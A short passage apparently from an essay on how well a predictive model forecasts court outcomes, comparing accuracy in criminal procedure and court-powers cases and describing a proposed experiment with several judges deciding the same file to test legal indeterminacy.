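The same uncertainty affects comparisons between areas of law. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases and 11 of 12 cases on the powers of courts. The law on criminal procedure may be less settled, or the model may be weaker in that area. Defendants who face prison may also pursue doubtful arguments that a company would drop. With more cases, checking calibration within each area would help reveal a weak model, but it couldn't separate the effect of unsettled law from that of litigants pursuing doubtful arguments.

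The direct test for indeterminacy is to give several judges the same complete file and have them decide separately. If they split evenly, the outcome depends on who decides, and no model could predict it from the file alone. Zambrano considered such an experiment but found it impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.
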